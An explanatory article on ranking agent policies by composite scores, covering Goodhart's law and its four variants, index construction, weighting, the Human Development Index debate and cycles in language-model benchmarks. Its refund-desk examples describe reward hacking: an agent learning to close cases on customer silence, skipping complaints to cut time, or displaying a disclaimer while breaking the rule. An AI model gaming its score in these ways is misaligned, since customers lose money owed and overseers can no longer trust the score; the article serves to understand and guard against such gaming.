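# Ranking agent policies by a single score, and how such scores are gamed

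## What a single score for agent behaviour is, and what gaming it means

A composite score is a single number that combines several measurements of how an agent behaves. An agent is anything that chooses actions to get something done, such as a person, a firm, a hospital or a piece of software. Public bodies rank schools and hospitals by composite scores. Companies use them to compare, buy and train AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These scores are practical because they turn many figures, such as six measurements for each of forty agents, into one ranked list. But an agent, or whoever builds it, can often raise the score without doing the work any better.

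### A refund desk as an example

Ranking agents means ranking their policies. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For example, if a shop uses a software agent to answer customers who want refunds, the policy determines what the agent does when the receipt is missing, when the deadline passed two days ago, or when the customer starts to swear. "Policy" here is a term from decision theory and doesn't refer to the shop's refund rules.

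The shop keeps a log of conversations and calculates three indicators from it, each measuring one aspect of the agent's behaviour. Success is the share of conversations that end with the case closed. Rule compliance is the share in which the agent broke none of the shop's rules. The third indicator is saving, which converts cost to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the cheapest. The shop then combines the three into one score with an aggregation rule, such as a weighted average that gives success a weight of 0.5, compliance 0.3 and saving 0.2. Agent A closes 90% of its cases, complies in 80% and has a saving of 0.70, so it scores 0.83. Agent B closes 80%, complies in 98% and has a saving of 0.60, so it scores 0.81 and ranks below A.

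The shop wants customers to get what it owes them, at an expense it can bear, and to come back. This is the true value, and no log records it. Closed cases are counted as solved problems, although some of those customers simply gave up. The composite score is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true value. If every broken rule means a television refunded to someone who never bought one, B is the better agent and the score ranks the two agents in the wrong order. A proxy is hackable when it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true value.

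In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, Braganza (2019) uses "proxy" for any mechanism that takes in information and produces a competitive ranking, including expert judgement. On this view, a panel that reads transcripts and votes for the best agent is as much a proxy as the weighted average, so the shop would still have the problem if it replaced one with the other. Braganza also expects proxies to tend to include the parts of a goal that are easiest to count, so the damage falls on the parts that are hard to count. At the refund desk, for example, the score includes minutes per conversation but not how clear an explanation is.

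Braganza models the proxy and the goal as two axes with an angle between them, and defines the information in the proxy as the cosine of that angle. At 0° the proxy is perfect. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so work aimed only at the proxy still helps the goal somewhat. At 90° such work does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. Braganza reasons that the angle drifts towards 90° as a system grows more complex and has more ways to fail, but this is an assumption of the model, not a measurement.

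Gaming means raising the score in ways that do not raise the true value, whether or not anyone intends it. A vendor who scripts an agent to close the case after ten seconds of silence is deliberately gaming the success indicator. A learning agent that picks up the same habit because closing on silence scored well is also gaming it, even though nobody planned it. Gaming by a trained agent is usually called reward hacking.

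### Describing, selecting and training

The shop can use its score in three ways. The mildest is to describe the agents it already runs by scoring them and printing a table. If nobody acts on the table, the agents behave as they would have anyway, so printing it doesn't weaken whatever link the indicators had to good service. The score may still be a poor measure for other reasons.

When the shop instead tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, it is selecting for high numbers, including those that are high for bad reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model this selection as a threshold. A "regulator", their word for whoever acts on the measure, admits only states of the world in which the measure reaches some value c, and a higher c means stronger selection. Braganza expresses the strength of selection as the fraction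 of competitors who lose, so at 0.9 an agent has to be in the top tenth to survive.

In training, the score shapes the policy itself. Each round adjusts the agent towards whatever scored higher, and the next round starts from the result. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as one such process, since each generation of states grows out of the ones that selection favoured before. Braganza's simulation also works this way. In every time step, some of the losers drop out, and offspring of the winners, with slightly altered practices, replace them. A software agent's training run can go through a very large number of such rounds without anyone checking what changed.

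Optimisation pressure is how hard people or processes search for, select or train policies to raise the score. It rises from description to selection to training because the search widens. Description involves no search. Selection covers a finite list of existing policies, usually built with more than this score in mind. Training can reach policies that no developer would have thought to write. So the same flaw in the score has different consequences in each use. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they actually want. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise say the problem's importance depends on how powerful the optimisation is.

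One use can also lead to another. A table published as description becomes a basis for selection once buyers consult it, and a training target once developers want to please those buyers. Governments came to treat the World Bank's Doing Business ranking of national regulation in much the same way.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the true value once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. The British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and in *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) described running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

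Goodhart's own short account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the background. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted some measure of the stock of money instead. Each country picked the monetary aggregate that had previously shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock, a property boom and bust, and sharply varying interest rates could account for some of the damage, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

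He meant the remark more or less as a joke. The same account describes it as a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in *Big data* by the think tank Radix UK, he said he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles. Chance may also explain part of the evidence. If each country picks the aggregate with the best record, its choice depends partly on luck, so some of the later disappointment would have come even if no bank or borrower had changed its behaviour.

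Goodhart's explanation does involve changed behaviour, both by the people subject to a target and by the authorities who set it. The people subject to the target have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet it. This is the core of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that changing the means of control changes how those under control behave. The authorities also like to show that they have met the target, and Goodhart adds that they may look away when they notice manipulation. For example, a shop that has told its board about a record success rate has little reason to ask how the agent closes its cases.

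The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a law similar to Goodhart's while working on the evaluation of social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant think he arguably did so first. According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell, who admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, pointed to police forces under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Some failed to record complaints, which made the statistic inaccurate. Some also undermined justice by offering burglars lighter sentences the more unsolved burglaries they confessed to, perhaps including burglaries by other people. Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover this damage to the process being measured. It matters for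 agents because a refund agent that closes cases when customers go silent leaves real customers without their money.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote came from the study of universities, two decades after Sydney. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Goodhart credits the now standard wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the spread of audit in British higher education.

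Strathern's version is catchier than Goodhart's and claims more. Goodhart described a tendency for a relationship between two variables to break down. Strathern's sentence omits "tend to", and read literally it would mean that nobody should ever choose an agent by its score. The monetary episode does not support that conclusion. How much less useful a measure becomes depends on how it fails and how hard people optimize for it.

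### Four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart

*New paper* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher there, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. He and David Manheim then worked them out. In their account, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The four mechanisms often occur together.

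**Regressional** Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measure. Let the score M equal the true value G plus random noise. Whoever selects for high M selects for high G and also for lucky noise, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. If G varies between agents with mean μ and variance τ², the noise has mean zero and variance σ², and both follow a normal distribution, then the best estimate of G for an agent with score m is

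μ + (m − μ) · τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose that refund agents average 70 points, and that true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 5. Half of a high-scoring agent's lead over the average is then expected to reflect true quality, and the rest is noise. For example, the agent at the top of a long ranking may owe part of its lead to an easy batch of test customers. The best of ten agents will score about 81 on average, with a true quality of about 75. The best of a thousand will score about 93, with a true quality of about 81. The gap between score and true quality roughly doubles with the larger pool, but the shop still gets a better agent.

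Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* rates it the easiest to beat, because a Bayesian estimate like the one above corrects for it. If all agents face equally noisy tests, though, the correction lowers the shop's expectations without changing which agent ranks first. The correction also depends on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

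**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the measure into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looked straight over the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change outside that range, as when an anemometer reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. In agent scoring, shorter conversations may go with better service when they last between four and twelve minutes, but training could then produce an agent that finishes in twenty seconds without reading the complaint. *Embedded Agency* considers this variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases and typical cases give no warning.

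A third failure, the **causal** one, becomes possible when somebody intervenes on the system instead of only choosing among its states. The proxy and the goal may move together because they share a cause, in which case changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, agents that apologise more may also solve more cases, because both habits come from careful reading, but training an agent to apologise does not make it solve more cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that predict human ratings and serve as the score in training, gives answer length as a possible instance. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to favour length, and training then yields longer answers of the same quality. The paper predicts that the effect will look much like the regressional one in experiments, so a designer who watches only the two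 curves may not be able to tell which effect is at work. Causal failure can occur even when the planner has the facts right. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner with a perfectly good model of wind speeds who builds so many windmills that the wind changes.

**Adversarial** Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. That party may exploit a selection it knows is coming, or respond to an incentive the regulator has created. The usual example of responding to an incentive is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as doubtful. In agent scoring, a vendor who learns that the compliance checker searches for a certain disclaimer might have the agent print the disclaimer and then break the rule.

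Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of the less obvious case, the one without incentives. The regulator's measure is its goal plus some error X. The other party knows this and favours options for which its own goal multiplied by X is high. If X is centred on zero, that product is uncorrelated with the party's goal across all options. Among the options the regulator selects, however, X tends to be high, so the correlation becomes positive. For example, if a shop's graders mistake chattiness for quality, a vendor who wants to sell extended warranties could offer the shop only agents that are both pushy and chatty. The shop would then select pushy agents by choosing those with high scores.

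*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded adversarial effects from its results, arguing that the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. It cautioned that its findings might not hold once models could do so. Even when the model is too weak, the vendor could still be an adversary.

### Two questions about any composite score

The first question about such a score, before anybody acts on it, is whether a single ranking exists. If one refund agent is at least as good as another on every indicator and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and any sensible aggregation rule will place it higher. Neither agent A nor agent B dominates the other, because A closes more cases and costs less, while B breaks fewer rules. If the shop swaps the weights on success and compliance, B moves ahead by 0.85 to 0.81, so "the better agent" may mean only the one favoured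 by the shop's choice of weights. Even if the shop settles on a ranking it can defend, the second question is whether the agents at the top will still serve customers better than those below them once the shop has selected and trained agents by the score and vendors have learned how it works.

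## How a composite score is built, and how far the ranking depends on the choices

Turning a table of measurements into a ranked list requires several decisions that the measurements do not settle. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a standard guide to making them. It deals with rankings of countries, but the arithmetic is the same for refund agents. Its ten steps run from a theory of what the score should measure to the publication of the results, and the OECD has followed them in later indexes of its own. In the middle steps, the builder produces the score by scaling the indicators to a common unit, giving each one a weight, and combining them with an aggregation rule.

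### Scaling

The shop measures success as a percentage, cost in pounds and speed in minutes, so adding the raw figures together would be meaningless. A common remedy is min-max scaling, which replaces each value x with

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the lowest and highest values of that indicator among the agents under comparison. The worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Standardisation instead subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every indicator the same spread. A builder can also replace values with ranks, which protects the score from outliers but throws away the distances between agents, or divide each value by a target or by the leader's value.

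Min-max scaling has the awkward property that an agent's score depends on which other agents it is compared with. Suppose the shop compares agents P, Q and R on success and compliance, with equal weights. P closes 90% of its cases and complies in 60%, Q has 80% and 75%, and R has 50% and 50%. Success ranges from 50% to 90%, so P scores 1 and Q scores 0.75. Compliance ranges from 50% to 75%, so P scores 0.4 and Q scores 1. Q ranks first with an average of 0.875, ahead of P's 0.70.

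Then another vendor enters agent S, which closes 60% of its cases and breaks a rule in every one. S comes last, but compliance now ranges from 0 to 75%, so P's 60% compliance scales to 0.8 instead of 0.4. P's score rises to 0.90 while Q's stays at 0.875, so P wins even though neither agent has changed its behaviour. A percentage point of compliance used to add 0.04 to the scaled indicator and now adds about 0.013, while a point of success still adds 0.025. Adding S cuts the effective weight of compliance to a third of what it was, although the official weights haven't changed. A vendor who sells P therefore has a reason to enter S.

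Standardisation doesn't prevent this, because S also stretches the standard deviation of compliance, and P again overtakes Q. Fixing the end points in advance, for example at 0 and 100, keeps Q ahead by 77.5 to 75 whoever else enters. The OECD describes the same instability over time, where new data can move the minimum or maximum and the builder then has to recalculate the old scores before comparing them with the new ones. Builders can also limit the effect of extreme values, as the Environmental Sustainability Index does by treating any value below the 2.5th percentile or above the 97.5th as if it lay at that percentile.

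Even the unit of measurement can affect the score. In an example from the handbook, the builder divides each country's temperature and humidity by the leading country's values and averages the two results. From 2003 to 2004, one country's score rises if temperature is in Celsius and falls if it is in Fahrenheit. Both changes are smaller than 0.0003, but their directions differ because the two scales put zero at different temperatures, which changes every ratio. The shop would have the same problem if it divided customer ratings by the leader's rating and then switched from a scale of 1 to 5 to a scale of 0 to 4.

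### Weights and dominance

Suppose the shop now tests three new candidates, with all three indicators on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent A has 0.95 on success, 0.40 on compliance and 0.80 on saving. Agent B has 0.70 on all three. Agent C has 0.60, 0.65 and 0.60. The most widespread aggregation rule is the weighted arithmetic mean,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where the x's are the scaled indicators and the w's are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, A scores 0.717, B 0.700 and C 0.617.

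A small change in the weights can reverse A's lead over B. If compliance has weight w, and success and saving split the rest equally, A scores 0.875 − 0.475w and B scores 0.70 for any w. A leads only while w is below about 0.37. Equal weighting sets w at 0.33, so a manager who thinks compliance matters slightly more than the other two indicators would pick B.

B scores higher than C under any positive weights, because its lead is 0.10 times the weight on success, plus 0.05 times the weight on compliance, plus 0.10 times the weight on saving. B is better on all three measures, so it dominates C. This is the only comparison the shop can defend without arguing about weights, since A dominates neither B nor C.

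Dominance becomes rarer as indicators multiply, because each new indicator is another on which the weaker agent might score higher. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers of large AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclosed, such as whether a developer stated the size of its model. Meta came first and Hugging Face second. The index groups its indicators into 13 dimensions. Meta scored higher on four, Hugging Face scored higher on four others, and they tied on five, so their order depends on the weights. Meta dominated Amazon, which came last. Hugging Face did not, although it averaged 52% across the dimensions to Amazon's 13%, because Amazon disclosed something about how it reduced its model's risks and Hugging Face disclosed nothing about this. A score that gave that dimension nearly all the weight could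 therefore rank Amazon above Hugging Face.

Because dominance settles so little, the source of the weights matters a lot. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Most indexes use equal weights, which can hide the lack of a good reason for any particular weights. Under equal weighting, each part of the subject also counts for more if the builder divides it into more indicators. If the shop splits compliance into refund limits, privacy and politeness but keeps success and saving as single indicators, compliance gets 60% of the score.

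Overlapping indicators raise a similar problem. In an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. Including both may count one thing twice, but having a website is different from using the internet, and a builder who halves their weights just because they correlate has not considered how much each one matters. The OECD advises looking at what the indicators mean as well as how they correlate.

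Several procedures derive weights from data or from expert judgment. Factor analysis computes them from the correlations among indicators. In budget allocation, each expert spreads a fixed number of points over the indicators, which becomes too taxing with more than about ten or twelve. The analytic hierarchy process asks experts to compare indicators two at a time. The "benefit of the doubt" approach gives each country the weights that maximize its score, so no government can complain that the weights are unfair, but several countries may tie for first place. In agent scoring, this approach would amount to letting every vendor choose the weights for its own product.

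### Arithmetic and geometric means

In an arithmetic mean, a surplus on one indicator offsets a deficit on another at a fixed rate. With weights wᵢ and wⱼ, losing one unit of indicator i lowers the score as much as losing wᵢ/wⱼ units of indicator j, whatever the agent's level on either. People tend to choose weights to reflect importance, but in the formula the ratios of the weights act as exchange rates between indicators. With equal weights, A can fully make up for poor compliance by closing enough extra cases.

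The arithmetic mean also assumes that the trade-off between two indicators doesn't depend on the values of the others. In the handbook's counterexample from ecology, several acidifying pollutants together damage plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. At the refund desk, a closed case is worth less if the agent broke a rule to close it, and a weighted sum can't represent this.

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the indicators instead of adding them:

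G = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₖ^wₖ.

With equal weights, A scores 0.672 and B scores 0.700, so B now wins. A small gain in indicator i is now worth (wᵢ/wⱼ) · (xⱼ/xᵢ) times as much as the same gain in indicator j, and this ratio rises as xᵢ falls. For A, a small gain in compliance is worth about 2.4 times as much as the same gain in success (0.95/0.40). For B, which scores the same on both, the ratio is 1.

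The handbook gives a starker example. One country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another has 6, 6, 6 and 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. If the first country raises one of its low values from 1 to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%, while the same one-point increase raises the second country's by only 4%. The geometric mean therefore rewards work on the weakest indicator, which is also why designers use it as a defence against gaming. But it needs positive values. If the shop has scaled its indicators by min-max, the worst agent on any one indicator scores 0 there, so its geometric mean is 0 however good it is at everything else.

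Some builders hold that a gain in one respect cannot make up for a loss in another, for example that economic growth cannot make up for environmental damage. The OECD considers both kinds of mean unsuitable for them and suggests a rule that compares countries in pairs and credits each with the weights of the indicators on which it does better. Such a rule ignores the size of each difference. With equal weights, it would rank A above B because A does better on two of the three indicators, even though B is far ahead on compliance. Arrow's impossibility theorem also shows that no rule of this type can have all the properties one would like.

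### How far the ranks move

To show how much these choices matter, the handbook recalculates the Technology Achievement Index for its top 23 countries. This United Nations index from 2001 has eight indicators, such as patents, internet access and years of schooling. The table shows the ranks of six countries under several methods. The first five columns of ranks use different weights, and all but "benefit of the doubt" use the same kind of weighted sum. The last two columns keep the weights equal and change the aggregation rule.

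| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Analytic hierarchy | Geometric mean | Pairwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 9 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Belgium | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

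Korea can rank second or sixteenth on the same data, depending on how the indicators are weighted and combined. It ranks high with weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which gave almost half the total weight to technology exports and enrolment in science and engineering, both strong in Korea. Its internet access and licence income were very low compared with the leaders', so its rank falls under the geometric mean, which penalises low values. Finland and the United States stay in the top three under all the methods.

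The team then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, recalculating the index many times with several choices varied at random. Each run drew a scaling method, an aggregation rule, a weighting procedure and one of 20 experts to supply the weights, and might leave out one indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank. The aggregation rule alone explained about 25% of the variation in that average shift, and leaving out an indicator about 15%. The weighting procedure explained only 4% by itself but mattered more in combination with other choices, and such combinations accounted for about half of the variation. Countries in the middle of the ranking moved most. When the team fixed the aggregation rule as the arithmetic mean, far fewer countries changed places.

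Scaling had practically no effect in these simulations, but the team compared scaling methods on a fixed list of countries, whereas agent S changed the ranking by joining the list. A shop that runs the same check on a fixed set of agents could therefore conclude that scaling is harmless and still see its top-ranked agent change when a new vendor enters.

A designer can easily repeat this procedure for agents by recomputing the ranking under each reasonable combination of choices. An agent that stays first in all of them can be ranked first without settling which weights are right. But if an agent's rank ranges from second to sixteenth, as Korea's does, any single published rank mostly reflects the method.

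### Stated weights and actual influence

Even with every choice fixed, an indicator's weight may be a poor guide to how much the indicator affects the ranking. If all refund agents comply in 95% to 97% of conversations, a weight of 0.3 on compliance can separate two of them by at most 0.006, while a weight of 0.5 on success can separate them by far more. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed a measure of this actual influence. Their "main effect" of indicator i on a score y is

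Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y).

The main effect of indicator i is the share of the variance in agents' scores that would disappear, on average, if all agents had the same value of that indicator. It equals the variance of the scores predicted from indicator i alone, divided by the variance of the actual scores. When the relationship between the indicator and the score is linear, the main effect is their squared correlation.

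Paruolo and colleagues open with the example of a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. Suppose the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the score. The paper gives 1.6% for each of the other two indicators, but its own formula for uncorrelated indicators gives 11%. The dean can remove this imbalance by standardising the indicators. But suppose teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. After standardising, their main effects are 0.66 each, against 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research in an index meant to weight them equally.

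Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to six published indexes. To summarise the mismatch, they divided each indicator's weight by that of the most heavily weighted indicator, and its main effect by that same indicator's main effect. They then recorded the largest difference between the two ratios for any indicator. Zero means that the indicators' relative influence matches their stated weights.

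The gap was 0.63 for the 2009 edition of the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by health, education and income. The index gave life expectancy and income per person weights of one third each, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. Yet all four main effects lay between 0.78 and 0.84 across 142 countries. Paruolo and colleagues describe the weights as "little more than cosmetic". Rich countries tend to have healthy and educated people, so each indicator alone produces nearly the same ranking.

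University tables showed smaller gaps, 0.36 for the 2008 ranking by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and 0.42 for the 2008 ranking in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. In the *Times* ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but accounted for only 9% of the sum of the main effects, while opinion surveys of academics and employers had more influence than their weights. The difference between the two rankings' gaps is uncertain, because the estimates depend on how closely the fitted curves follow the data, and their plausible ranges overlap. The largest gap, 0.91, was for the Sustainable Society Index. Two of its components each had a weight of two sevenths, but their main effects were 0.64 and 0.06, because some of the index's components were negatively correlated.

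A builder can try to correct such a gap by calculating the weights that would give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues derived a formula for this and tried it on five of the indexes. In four of them, the only weights that would have produced the stated importance included negative ones, so a country would have lost points for improving on the components with negative weights.

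They also suggest that main effects could help a country decide which indicator to work on. This seems doubtful, because a main effect describes differences among countries and includes everything that usually comes along with an indicator. A country that raises only school enrolment doesn't get the wealth and health that tend to accompany high enrolment elsewhere. The weights hardly affected the order of countries, but they did determine how much a country's score rose when it improved a single indicator. Under the 2009 formula, a rise of 0.1 in scaled enrolment added 0.011 to the score, and the same rise in life expectancy added 0.033.

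### The trade-offs inside the Human Development Index

In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme, which publishes the Human Development Index, replaced the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean of three equally weighted components:

HDI = (health · education · income)^(1/3).

The new formula was meant to stop a country from making up fully for bad health with high income. By the measure of Paruolo and colleagues, the new edition is very well balanced. The main effects of its three components are 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, a gap of only 0.07. They found that an arithmetic mean of the same components would also have been balanced, so the balance is not due to the new formula.

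In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected that the new version had reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and argued that most users would probably not realise by how much. Under a geometric mean with equal weights, a small gain in the health score raises the index as much as a gain in the income score that is larger or smaller by the ratio of income to health. That ratio is about 0.95 for a rich country scoring 0.90 on income and 0.95 on health, but 0.20 for a poor country scoring 0.10 on income and 0.50 on health. Under the earlier arithmetic mean, equal gains in health and income counted equally in both countries.

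The geometric index can perversely rise when people are dying earlier. Suppose the poor country's health component falls by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.45, while its income component grows by an eighth, from 0.10 to 0.1125, and education stays the same. The product of health and income rises from 0.0500 to about 0.0506, so the geometric index goes up, whereas the arithmetic index would go down. The geometric rule is meant to protect the weakest component, which in this country is income, so a small gain in income outweighs a larger loss in health.

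Ravallion found the opposite problem with schooling. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the journal version, finds that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. It proposes an alternative index that has less troubling trade-offs but still treats components as imperfect substitutes. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion called it puzzling that a series of reports so committed to health values longer lives in poor countries so little, and suggested that the index's builders may not have considered which trade-offs were acceptable.

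Francisco Rodríguez defended the index. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez argued that trade-offs, including the implied money values of life and schooling, were not relevant to the index and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion replied that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Ravallion answered a further defence of the new formula in the *Journal of Economic Inequality* in 2011.

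Ravallion seems right that the trade-offs exist, since any formula that lets a gain on one component offset a loss on another implies a rate of exchange between them. That rate starts to matter when a ministry wants to move up the ranking, because it shows where effort would raise the score most. In a poor country, it favours income over health.

Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, complicates the case for Ravallion's alternative. Zambrano agreed that the family of indices from which Ravallion chose has more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index, but found that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings. He traced both faults to particular axioms, the formal conditions from which each index follows, and showed how to build an index that avoids them. Checking only the ranking or only the trade-offs can therefore miss a serious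 fault in the other. Balanced main effects do not protect against such faults either, as the 2010 index shows.

### Checking a score against outcomes

A score can pass all these tests and still measure the wrong thing. The OECD advises builders to compare it with something outside the index that it ought to predict. For example, a linear fit on the Technology Achievement Index explains 47% of the variance in income per person across OECD countries. But rich countries can also afford more technology, so the correlation doesn't show that the index captures a cause of wealth. The builder also has to remove any indicator that appears on both sides of the comparison, so if the shop checks its score against customer complaints, the score can't include complaints.

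Most composite indexes are never checked against real outcomes, because nobody can measure those outcomes directly. The Global Health Security Index was an exception. Published in October 2019, it ranked 195 countries by their preparedness for epidemics, using 140 questions grouped into 85 sub-indicators, 34 indicators and six categories. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2. A few months later COVID-19 spread around the world, and in February 2020 President Trump cited the ranking as evidence that the United States was well prepared.

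*Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020) compared the index with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people in June 2020. The United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, all in the top seven of the index, were among the worst-hit countries. New Zealand, with a middling 54.0 points, did much better than its rank implied, as did Jamaica and Fiji, ranked 147th and 168th. Of 178 countries, only 20 had a death-rate rank within 20 places of their preparedness rank. About 39 would be expected if the two rankings were unrelated, so the index did worse than chance on this measure.

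Kaiser and colleagues blame the layers of judgement and uncertainty between the questions and the final score. Earlier critics they cite had criticised the arbitrary weights and the inconsistent scales, since some indicators could take only 0 or 100 while others used the whole range. Kaiser and colleagues also consider whether governments failed to use the capacity they had, or whether weakly prepared countries compensated with stricter measures. They accept that politics played a part but reject it as the whole explanation, because the index claimed to cover everything relevant that was publicly known.

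However, their comparison isn't enough to judge the index in general. It covers the first months of a pandemic that had reached some countries much earlier than others. Rich countries tend to score well on preparedness, but they also have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. Reported deaths also depend on testing. Detection and reporting make up one of the index's six categories, so a country that is bad at finding cases loses points on the index and also records fewer of its deaths. This would make low-ranked countries look successful even if the index measured preparedness correctly. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge doubts about testing in some countries, and they looked more closely at 29 countries with high household incomes, where a lack of resources was less likely to decide the outcome. Neither step corrects for age or for missing deaths. A fairer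 test would compare each country's excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year) with the toll expected for a population of its age.

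## Whether several criteria can be reduced to one ranking

Anyone can turn a ranking of finitely many agents into a score by giving the last-place agent 1 point, the next one up 2, and so on. The ranking only has to be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of agents (a tie counts as a comparison), and transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B above C, A also ranks above C. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) describes such a scoring function as an encoding of a preference.

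Any ranking can therefore be expressed as a score, and the hard part is getting a ranking from the criteria. The shop's agents may rank differently on success, compliance and saving. The shop needs a rule that combines these rankings into one, and it should be able to defend that rule to a vendor who lost.

### Majorities that go in circles

With equal weights, the pairwise rule from the OECD's handbook is a majority vote among the criteria, in which one agent beats another if more criteria favour it. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, applied this rule to language models from 2023 and 2024. Their data came from HELM, a public evaluation suite that records several metrics for each model, and covered MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Three of the models had these results in formal logic, where lower is better for time and length:

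| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, and Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. But GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the majorities form a cycle and no ranking is consistent with all three. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

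Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find, but not that majority voting usually fails. In a separate experiment with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases. That figure is probably too optimistic for a buyer, because many of the metric sets contained several nearly identical measures of accuracy. When the three criteria were accuracy, time and length, the ranking was consistent in 81% of cases.

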